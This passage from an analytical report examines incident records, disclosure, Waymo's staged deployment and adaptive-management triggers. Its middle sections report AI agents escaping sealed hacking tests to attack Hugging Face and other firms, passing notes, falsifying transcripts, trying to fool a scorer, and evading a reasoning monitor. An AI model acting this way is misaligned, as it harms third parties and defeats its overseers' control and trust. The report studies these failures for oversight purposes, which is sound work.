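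Effects on society are even harder to measure, because the simulation counts bad replies but does not follow the people who receive them. In real use, 32 of every 100,000 replies encouraged emotional reliance, but that rate does not show how many users became dependent. Researchers would have to follow people for months, as Fujitani and her colleagues did with the anglers. They could randomly give some volunteers a new model later than others, but people without access might still be affected by propaganda or by changes at school. Comparing whole schools or towns, much as the angling study compared whole clubs, would capture more of these indirect effects.

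None of the studies directly tested whether release makes the next model safer. To test this, a developer could list 20 minor failures and, after a release, randomly choose ten that its engineers may fix using data from public use. For the other ten, they would use only laboratory tests and internal use. If the first ten became much rarer in the next model than the others, that would be direct evidence that public release had made it safer, at least for failures mild enough to include in such an experiment.

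## What incident records and disclosures show outsiders

Developers can check their own logs to see whether they learned from a release, but outsiders have to rely on complaints, news reports, company statements and occasional independent investigations. The clearest sign they can look for is a failure that recurs after someone has warned the company. Similar failures may have different causes, so a repeat doesn't prove that the company learned nothing, but it does show that whatever it learned was not enough to prevent another failure.

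### Complaints about Bing before its launch

Microsoft launched a preview of its new Bing search engine, with a built-in chatbot, in February 2023. Within days, users were posting conversations in which the chatbot insulted and threatened them. At least one user had reported similar behaviour 11 weeks before the launch, when someone in India complained on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022 that a chatbot named Sydney had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the exchange was genuine, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing and that tests in India had begun in late 2020. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, found the same arguing and gaslighting in the old thread as in the new complaints. He later added that the forum had gone offline, so the thread can now be checked only in an archived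 copy.

Accounts of what Microsoft knew are hard to reconcile. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* quotes a member of the Bing team who said it had received "literally zero negative feedback of this type" and later conceded that his team had apparently missed some cases. But according to The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023), the company had spent months adjusting its models to fix aggressive replies dating back to November. Either Microsoft didn't notice the problem, or it noticed and failed to fix it. Both could be true of different teams if the people tuning the model never told those tracking feedback.

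The warning was also weak because it came from very few users and concerned an earlier model. After the launch, Microsoft took about ten days to limit conversations to five turns. It responded faster to the public release than it had to two years of small tests, though probably as much because of embarrassment as because of better data.

### Warnings about Grok

There were clear warnings about Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that men were replying to women's photos on X by asking Grok to undress the women, and that it was producing pictures of them in underwear or swimwear. In August xAI released a video generator with a "spicy" setting, and a journalist at The Verge got a topless video of Taylor Swift from it without asking for nudity. Consumer groups asked regulators to investigate.

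In late December, after xAI made it easier to edit photos on X, users generated huge numbers of sexualised images with Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X first restricted the feature to paying customers, then announced in mid-January that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Reuters journalists tested the change with photos of themselves, telling Grok that the subjects had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of their first 55 requests, although its public account on X had become more restrained.

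xAI's control over its own instructions to Grok also failed twice. In May 2025 the company blamed an unauthorised edit to the system prompt when Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, and promised reviews of future edits and round-the-clock monitoring. In July another faulty update led Grok to praise Hitler, and it stayed live for 16 hours.

The pictures are the clearer case, because the failure was the same each time and xAI made its main change about eight months after the first report. Outsiders still can't tell why the change took so long. xAI may have overlooked the reports, or its managers may have read them and decided that the feature was worth keeping despite the problems, in which case better monitoring would not have helped.

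### Alarms before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, so it had switched off some of the safeguards its products have and tried to seal the test off from the internet. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The break-in is therefore evidence about testing, and only indirectly about public deployment, but it left an unusually detailed record of earlier warnings.

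OpenAI traces the trouble to early May, when an agent in training that could not finish its task tried to get out through a store of software packages that many agents shared. Others began leaving notes for one another there, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. A team at OpenAI saw both kinds of behaviour around then. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, which the staff on call traced to a hacking test, but they let the run continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the store. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the routes the agents had used and resumed testing on 7 July. On 8 July agents got out through a different flaw, and from 11 to 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

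OpenAI noticed the problem three times, and its one substantial repair held for about a day. That repair closed holes in the software but didn't address the agents' habit of looking for them. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI later found that some training runs had rewarded models for getting results by unintended methods. The leaders responsible for incident response had also not grasped the importance of the agents' notes. OpenAI now says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

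OpenAI learned partly from the victim, Hugging Face, that its own agents were behind the attack. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*, OpenAI was investigating suspicious activity on its own network when, on 20 July, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's agents had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI told the public the next day.

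### One supplier and four companies

Other break-ins that year had a simpler cause. Irregular, a security firm that several developers hire, ran hacking exercises that were supposed to be offline, but a configuration error left them connected to the internet. Models that could not find their fictional target looked elsewhere and attacked real companies. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) describes three such intrusions by Google's models, which reportedly took no information. Anthropic and Meta reported similar cases, and Irregular's tests of OpenAI models had the same fault.

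The table lists the date of each main case and the date it was disclosed. The dates for Google and Meta come from *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

| Case (2026) | Break-in | Developer learned of it | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | January | August | 9 September |
| Anthropic, three other models | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
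| Google, Gemini | May | Late July | 18 September |
| Meta, Muse Spark | May | Late July | 5 August |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |

The developers failed to notice what had happened in their own tests. They weren't ignoring each other's public warnings, since none of these break-ins has a published date after 21 July, when OpenAI made the first disclosure. Anthropic's January case could have taught them the most. If someone had read that transcript at the time and told Irregular, the firm could have closed the connection before the break-ins of April and May.

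Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) credits OpenAI's announcement with prompting Anthropic's own review, which started on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. Irregular says it told the developers concerned in late July, and Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reports that Meta confirmed its incident on 5 August. OpenAI's admission helped at least one other company find, in three days, break-ins that the victims had not detected either, and none of this required a public release.

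Reports differ on when Irregular informed Google. 凤凰网's *Gemini入侵三家公司，谷歌为何数月后才披露？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, gives May, while the Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) gives the end of July. The later date fits better with Anthropic's statement that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until July. If the earlier date were right, Google and Irregular would have known about a dangerous fault for two months while other companies' models ran in the same kind of test.

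Constantin concludes that the Irregular cases mainly show one supplier's bad management, and much less four companies losing control of their models. This is a fair correction to a count of four separate breakouts, but it doesn't explain the Hugging Face attack, in which agents broke through a barrier that OpenAI had put up, or a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. In that case, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

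### What the investigators could see

Two investigations went further than the first announcements, and each changed the explanation. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, to study its agents' behaviour. Early reports, including one in The Decoder, said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

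Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They had already worked out how to produce the answer code for any task, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject a code they had not earned. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, much of it about ways to fool this imaginary check, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents' motive matters for the repair, because a company that thinks they were after answers may only hide the answers better.

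METR's three investigators had six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits, and about 1,300 transcripts. They couldn't read that many, so they relied heavily on AI systems that they describe as often unreliable. Their remit covered why the agents acted as they did, but not the matters that would show whether OpenAI had learned from experience: the incidents in May, OpenAI's handling of the warnings and its planned repairs.

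OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets, while METR's private report had more than 100. METR says that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. It admits that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting choices. METR stands by its findings, and its candour about these influences makes them more believable, but it depends on companies' goodwill for access, as Anthropic's partners did.

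Anthropic investigated itself first, and in September it withdrew part of its July account. That account had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote. To test the models' apparent beliefs, researchers restarted them partway through the incidents and edited the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the targets might be real, Mythos 5 kept attacking at about the same rate, and it stopped only when they made the evidence unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing its task.

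In July Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because its newest model, an internal research version, had stopped by itself after realising that its target was real. When researchers used the same method to rerun that model from points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most of the reruns, so stopping may have been luck. Google has similarly argued that its Gemini models were not misaligned because they stopped whenever they realised they had entered a real company. A few reruns could easily check that claim.

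Anthropic reports that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, because it had never tested models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed real with simulated features. It found no single root cause. In a simulated copy of the worst incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The newer models did better, but they acted only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated. Anthropic also found that a monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning.

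Anthropic's first scan covered 141,006 test runs and found six that involved break-ins, or about one in 23,500. The scan missed a batch of transcripts that contained the January case. Anthropic discovered the batch in August while gathering material for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Preparing for an outside review therefore improved the company's own search. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR at least eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission for employees to share confidential information. Those terms are much broader than the ones METR had at OpenAI.

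### Counting incidents

Most failures are never investigated. Incident databases are meant to make up for this by collecting published reports. The AI Incident Database relies on submissions that editors check, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor compiled largely by machine from news stories.

The OECD's entries on the Irregular break-ins show why counting entries is risky. On 6 August, the OECD filed two entries about Meta's single breach. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) records no damage, while *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) records harm to property. Four days later, the OECD combined the Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI cases in one entry, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access by Major AI Models* (2026). A fourth entry, *Anthropic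 AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated 1 September, although Anthropic had announced those incidents in July. Adding up the entries would count one supplier's mistake four times, with conflicting records of whether it caused harm.

Totals over time are also hard to interpret. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. The increase could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more interest from journalists. If AI use doubled over the same period, incidents per use fell by 22%. A database also can't include unpublished incidents, so in June 2026 it would have shown none of the break-ins in Irregular's tests, although models from at least three developers had already carried them out.

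A database is more useful for looking up precedents, where one well-dated entry helps more than a total count of incidents. Someone investigating Grok's images in January 2026 could find the reports from the previous May and August and ask xAI what it had done about them.

The missing denominators would have to come from the companies, and few supply them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on whether they publish 100 kinds of information. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers revised the index between the two editions, so new companies and harder questions may explain part of the fall. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The topics that companies disclosed least about included how people used their models after release and what effects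 that use had. An outsider would need that information to check a claim that release makes AI safer.

### Duties to report

Three laws now require some developers to report serious failures to a government, or soon will.

| Law | Time limit for a report | What the public will see |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code suggests 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The Act does not require publication of the reports |
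| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A yearly anonymised summary, starting in January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Nothing yet, because the duties start in January 2027 |

By early December 2026, none of these laws had required anyone to publish even the number of reports received. Regulators may have received useful reports, but outsiders can't tell how many, if any.

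The definitions also have gaps, and may not cover the 2026 break-ins. Most of California's categories of "critical safety incident" require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and an agent taking over another company's servers is none of these. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking, and nobody had asked for false records, so this category might apply. But the company makes the first judgement, and the public can't check it.

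European law has a different gap. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether the exemption covers a sealed exercise that someone accidentally connected to the internet. In the United States, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Meta calling for federal standards for testing, containment and disclosure before "a more consequential incident" forces the government to act.

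### Reasons for saying less

Developers can reasonably keep some of this information private. A transcript of a break-in can identify the victim and describe an unfixed weakness. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the victims, and released only a lightly redacted record of the Mythos 5 case. Ordinary users' conversations are even more sensitive. Companies also regard their models' written reasoning as a trade secret, which is why OpenAI restricted what METR could quote.

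These arguments concern how much detail a company publishes and when. A company can withhold the method and the victim's name and still publish what kind of failure occurred, when staff noticed it and what they changed. OpenAI told the maker of the compromised software about the first flaws on 6 July so that the maker could start on a repair. OpenAI also publishes rates of sensitive conversations without publishing the conversations. Companies can give an outsider confidential access to whatever must stay secret, as Anthropic does under its agreement with METR.

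Google gave different reasons for its silence. It judged that its models had not been misaligned, compared them to ethical hackers, and felt that the intrusions did not require public disclosure. But in a discussion of how companies should report incidents, Kai Chen, who leads alignment work at OpenAI, said that a finding can be worth sharing even if it caused no harm and revealed no wider pattern, according to 凤凰网. The events of July support that view, because Anthropic found its own cases only after reading about someone else's. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's initial statement brief and vague. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* reported that Meta did promise a full retrospective.

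The hardest objection to answer is that disclosure exposes a company to litigation. In the week that OpenAI published its technical report, Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve documents. A detailed account of missed warnings is very useful to a plaintiff, so a company's lawyers will usually advise a short one. If only the companies that disclose get sued, other companies will learn not to disclose.

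Aviation addresses a similar problem by protecting people who report their own mistakes. American pilots who promptly report unintentional violations to a confidential system run by NASA can avoid some penalties. California offers more limited protection by exempting incident reports from public records requests, which may encourage fuller reports but keeps them from outside researchers. The other remedy is to make reporting compulsory for everyone, so that staying silent also carries a legal risk. Companies could still dispute which events count, and if the law required them to report only that an incident had occurred, outsiders would not learn from the report whether anyone had raised an alarm six weeks before.

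## Driverless cars: staged release with counted outcomes

Companies that run driverless cars in the United States must report their crashes. The largest, Alphabet's Waymo, has opened its cars to the public in stages, and regulators can halt a stage. Waymo publishes its mileage as well as its crashes, so outsiders can check its safety claims much more closely than they can check a chatbot developer's.

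### Permission at each stage

Waymo began in 2009 as a Google project. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American car insurers fund.) In California, two state agencies control the steps:

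1. A company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test cars with a safety driver at the wheel.
2. It needs a second DMV permit to test them with nobody at the wheel.
3. To open the cars to the public, it needs a DMV deployment permit. A taxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers and charge fares.
4. The DMV must approve new areas and new kinds of road.

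Waymo divides these steps further. Its employees rode on Phoenix freeways from early 2024, but customers could not do so until November 2025.

Since 2014, California has required companies testing driverless cars to report crashes, including those with only minor damage. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, added a national requirement in 2021. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA heard from Waymo the same day, received the required report five days later and opened an investigation.

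However, the federal rule does not require companies to report their mileage. Waymo reports it voluntarily, but its competitors do not. IIHS counted 50 significant crashes involving cars from Cruise, a former Waymo rival, but could not calculate a crash rate without the mileage.

### Fewer injuries than human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Its cars were in about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected at the human rate. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less common, but that figure is based on only about three Waymo crashes, where 58 were expected.

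Waymo's researchers calculated the human rate from police crash records and estimates of miles driven. They excluded freeways and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human injury rate, because drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that increase, the human rate would be about 2.6, and the reduction would still be about 74%.

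Waymo did this analysis itself, although it published the methods in peer-reviewed papers and lets anyone download the data. IIHS made a separate comparison using federal reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024, keeping only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

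The two injury figures agree closely, but the IIHS study includes only 64 driverless crashes. Its San Francisco result was also much weaker, at 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. Both studies rely on Waymo's own reports and mileage, and Waymo's website quotes an IIHS executive under the heading of research partners. IIHS has shown some independence from the company, since its president said the present data system was inadequate for "continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

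This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on city streets. It is weaker evidence on whether Waymo learns from its mistakes, because the analysis pools every version of the software. The crash rate may have fallen, however. A worked example on Waymo's website uses 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. By June 2026 the total was about 80. If the two counts are comparable, the rate over the next 200 million miles was about 0.23 per million, half the earlier rate. The current rate differs little between cities, so a change in where the cars drive probably doesn't explain the fall. Rates for each software version would be better evidence, but Waymo says that dividing the data makes the estimates less certain.

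Waymo also says it has not driven far enough to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. US crashes kill roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, about three people would die over the distance Waymo has driven, so one fatal crash more or less would greatly change the comparison.

### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past such buses after stopping for them. Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that made them move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior, and the software in some cars then determined that they were blocking the school bus and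 should move.

Waymo put this release on most of its fleet in mid-September and recorded the first known violation on 22 September. The earlier, limited rollout had apparently not revealed the problem, which isn't surprising because the problem was rare. The cars received 12 citations linked to it between 25 September and 14 November, while driving about two million miles a week, or about one citation per 1.2 million miles.

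Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed new software on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed a formal recall in December, which involved only a software update because Waymo owns its whole fleet. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed its cars were now better than human drivers in this situation.

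The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure the district about the update, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The cars in some of those five cases may not yet have received the new software. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, and Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had done so.

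Waymo's cars were still driving in Austin at those times in January. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes a car that stopped correctly for a bus on the morning of 12 January and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. This violation had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall. Correcting the software's judgement was not enough, because a remote assistant could still overrule it with a wrong answer.

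In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo had finished installing it. The fix may still have reduced how often each car committed violations. The faulty software was on most of the fleet for only about two months before the repair was complete, so more violations could occur in the longer period afterwards even at a lower rate.

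Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer and police don't cite every violation. The best measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped bus, compared with the same rate for human drivers. Human drivers might not do well on this measure either, since five other vehicles passed the same bus in the January incident.

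### Driving into closed freeway lanes

Waymo's second problem took longer to appear after the company launched freeway rides, and it has not yet been solved. In April 2026 six Waymo cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some operational changes. On 18 May seven cars drove between cones into active construction lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

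In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gives two causes. Some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, and some gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The company began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports eight more entries between 1 October and 6 November, the day Waymo released another update to reduce them. Three days later, three more cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101. In a separate incident that week, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

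On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways until it shows that it has an effective fix. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a DMV spokesman, who said the incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed earlier incidents in May. The order covered only California, but Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets too. It filed a new recall for all 4,488 of its cars on 19 November, and at the end of the month it was still working on the remedy.

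The regulator acted before anyone was hurt, since Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes. Waymo's favourable average against human drivers could not reveal this specific failure because the comparison excludes freeways. Even if it included them, entering a closed lane would not count as a crash.

Each time, Waymo noticed the problem quickly and changed what its cars did, but the repairs did not last. Philip Koopman had criticised the company's quick repairs in June, before the autumn incidents, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*. A few days without an entry after an update prove very little, because eight entries in 37 days is only about one every four and a half days. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about four weeks without an entry to be 95% confident that an update had at least halved that rate. It would probably need longer, because several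 cars often enter the same closure.

Waymo also probably did not need paying passengers to discover this failure. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* notes that construction is a daily feature of American freeways and concludes that the service was not ready for them. More driving with employees, or staged closures on a test track, might have revealed the problem. But Waymo had carried employees on freeways for almost two years before the launch. Either that stage included too few closures, or the company did not act on what it saw.

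### What Cruise left out

The case of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, shows what happens when a regulator cannot trust a company's reports. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. The DMV says it saw video only up to the first stop and learned about the dragging later from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video, that a poor internet connection had probably interfered, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud.

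On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. It later admitted giving NHTSA a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

Cruise's engineers could learn from the recording whether or not the DMV saw it, and the company did update the software that had made the car pull over. But the DMV needed to know what the cars had done to judge whether they should stay on the road. Waymo has had many more incidents of one kind, but has so far lost access only to freeways in one state. The cases also differ in severity, since a woman was badly injured in the Cruise crash. Even so, a company that has watched both cases has a strong reason to report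 its failures in full.

### Harms that are hard to count

Like Waymo, a chatbot developer can within days install a fix on every copy it runs, and it can count conversations much as Waymo counts miles. Waymo's other advantages are harder to reproduce.

| | Waymo's taxis | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of use | Published miles, by city | Conversations, which developers rarely publish in comparable form |
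| Harm | Usually visible at a known time and place | Often delayed, private or far from the conversation |
| Comparison | Human drivers in the same areas | No agreed alternative |
| Permission | California can withdraw it for one kind of road | No American agency grants it for each stage |

Miles on similar streets are roughly interchangeable, so a crash rate has a fairly clear meaning. Conversations vary much more, so a chatbot's failure rate could halve because millions of new users ask it for recipes, without the chatbot becoming any safer for people asking about suicide.

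Other people can also see what a car does. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, and another driver filmed the Waymo car that tried to pass the highway patrol. These recordings do not depend on Waymo's monitoring, whereas a conversation with a chatbot usually has no witness except the user.

Even when someone knows about a harm, its cause may be unclear. A person who becomes isolated after months of talking to a chatbot might have become isolated anyway, or might have been worse off without it. Researchers can compare a driverless car's crashes with those of human drivers over the same distance, but the alternative to a chatbot might be a doctor, a search engine, a friend or nobody at all, depending on the user. The new duties to report serious AI incidents will not provide a comparison with those alternatives.

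Regulators can also restrict a car more easily than a language model. The DMV could ban driverless cars from freeways and still allow them on city streets, because it's clear which roads are freeways. A rule against helping with dangerous chemistry has no such clear boundary, since a student and a poisoner may ask the same question.

Developers could get closer to Waymo's position with narrower products. For the assistant in the pharmacy example, they could count wrong doses per 1,000 questions and compare that rate with pharmacists'. A regulator could approve it for adults before children. Utah has used a similar approach for an AI that prescribes acne treatments, with doctors checking every prescription for the first 100 patients and fewer after that.

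## Rules that tie findings to decisions

California's DMV barred Waymo from freeways after judging that its repairs had failed too often. A decision trigger, by contrast, is a limit that an agency or company commits to beforehand. American land and wildlife agencies have made many such commitments, and because people can sue these agencies, judges have had to decide which ones were firm enough to count legally.

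### What judges asked of adaptive plans

The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the likely effects of a major action before they take it. Adaptive management lets them act first and adjust later, so a project's opponents may argue in court that an agency has used it to avoid the study. *Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies* (Fischman and Ruhl, 2016) analysed the federal court opinions published up to 1 January 2015 to find which practices judges criticised most. The main faults were unclear objectives and processes, missing monitoring thresholds, and no defined action once a result crossed a threshold. Fischman and Ruhl call a plan with these gaps "AM-lite", a kind of passive adaptive management that leaves out the steps needed to learn from the results.

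Court cases are a biased sample, because only plans that somebody challenges reach a judge. Judges also defer to agencies on scientific questions, so a plan they uphold may still be poor. But their opinions show how well a plan's promises withstand close reading by an opposing lawyer.

Two court cases about the same pair of Californian water projects illustrate the difference. *Decision-making Triggers in Adaptive Management* (Nie and Schultz, 2011) describes a plan to protect the delta smelt, a small fish. The monitoring was clear, but crossing the threshold only started a process in which officials could choose whether to act. In 2007 a court found this insufficient. A year later, a court considered a plan for salmon and related fish that set water temperature limits at named places. If the water got warmer, the projects would breach their permit, and the agencies would have to reopen their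 review before announcing the next year's water deliveries. The court treated that process as enforceable.

The courts did not accept numerical triggers alone. On the Columbia River, where dams threaten salmon, agencies promised to respond if the four-year average number of adult fish fell so low that the historical record gave it less than a 10% likelihood, with an early warning at 20%. Three states supported the plan, but Oregon objected that the triggers would lead to plans and studies instead of measures to help the fish. In 2011 a judge rejected the wider plan for the dams because it relied on future actions that were not reasonably certain to happen. He distinguished adjusting a list of specific measures from promising "to figure it all out in the future".

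Judges have also objected to agencies that act first and promise research afterwards. The Forest Service wanted to give off-road vehicles more access to a network of trails and proposed further study of the effect on wildlife. A court halted the project in 2006 and called the approach "build first, study later". In a case about grizzly bears, an appeals court wrote that it is not enough to invoke adaptive management "as an answer to scientific uncertainty" (quoted in Environmental Defense Fund, 2018).

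In an earlier article, *Adaptive Management in the Courts*, Fischman and Ruhl concluded that even the lighter version, without the large experiments Walters wanted, can work and survive a lawsuit if agencies design it with more discipline. Glicksman (2022), who reviewed lawsuits over adaptive management on federal land, likewise thinks agencies can reconcile it with their duty to study effects in advance. A developer that releases a model to study it has no equivalent duty under federal law, and competitors and customers have little chance of challenging its plan in court.

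### A 15% trigger for mule deer

Nie and Schultz looked at eight plans with triggers and concluded that most were contingency planning. The agencies had promised to respond to bad news, but had not designed the work to find out what caused it. One of the eight plans, for the Pinedale Anticline gas field in Wyoming, had a trigger with a clear threshold, and monitoring results crossed it within two years.

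In 2008 the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), the federal agency in charge, allowed 4,399 more wells there and lifted earlier restrictions on winter drilling. In return, it promised mitigation if the number of mule deer wintering on a plateau called the Mesa fell by 15% compared with the larger herd they belong to. *Mule Deer Monitoring in the Pinedale Anticline Project Area* (Sawyer and Nielson, 2016) estimates that 2,088 deer wintered on the Mesa in 2009–10, 27% below the baseline of 2,856, while the larger herd had grown by 2%. The relative decline crossed the threshold again the next winter.

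High Country News reported that the BLM responded by proposing to fertilise the vegetation, thin the sagebrush and sow new plants. The agency did not require any change in drilling, and its local manager promised not to stop winter drilling until it had thoroughly tested every other treatment. Richard Whitley, who had worked on adaptive management at the BLM, objected that "you can't call it adaptive management if you reach indicators and refuse to change".

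But the manager was probably following the plan. A draft of the *Wildlife Monitoring and Mitigation Matrix* lists the responses in order. Officials would first seek voluntary protection of undeveloped land, then improve habitat, then buy land or rights over it. They would consider the layout or pace of drilling only after using up these options, which would take several years according to the draft. Even then, they would only "recommend" a change to the gas companies and the BLM. The 15% threshold therefore required the agency to act, but left open the most important decision, which was whether to change the drilling.

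It was also hard to tell whether the population had crossed the threshold. A 15% fall from the baseline is 428 deer, and the 2009–10 estimate had a standard error of 325, which is the typical size of its chance error. With errors that large, an unchanged population would seem to cross the threshold about one winter in eleven, even if the figure for the larger herd were exact. A real 15% fall would be missed about half the time. WyoFile reported that independent reviewers found the plan's wildlife monitoring unsound and incapable of detecting the declines that were supposed to trigger protection. The gas companies had helped write the monitoring requirements.

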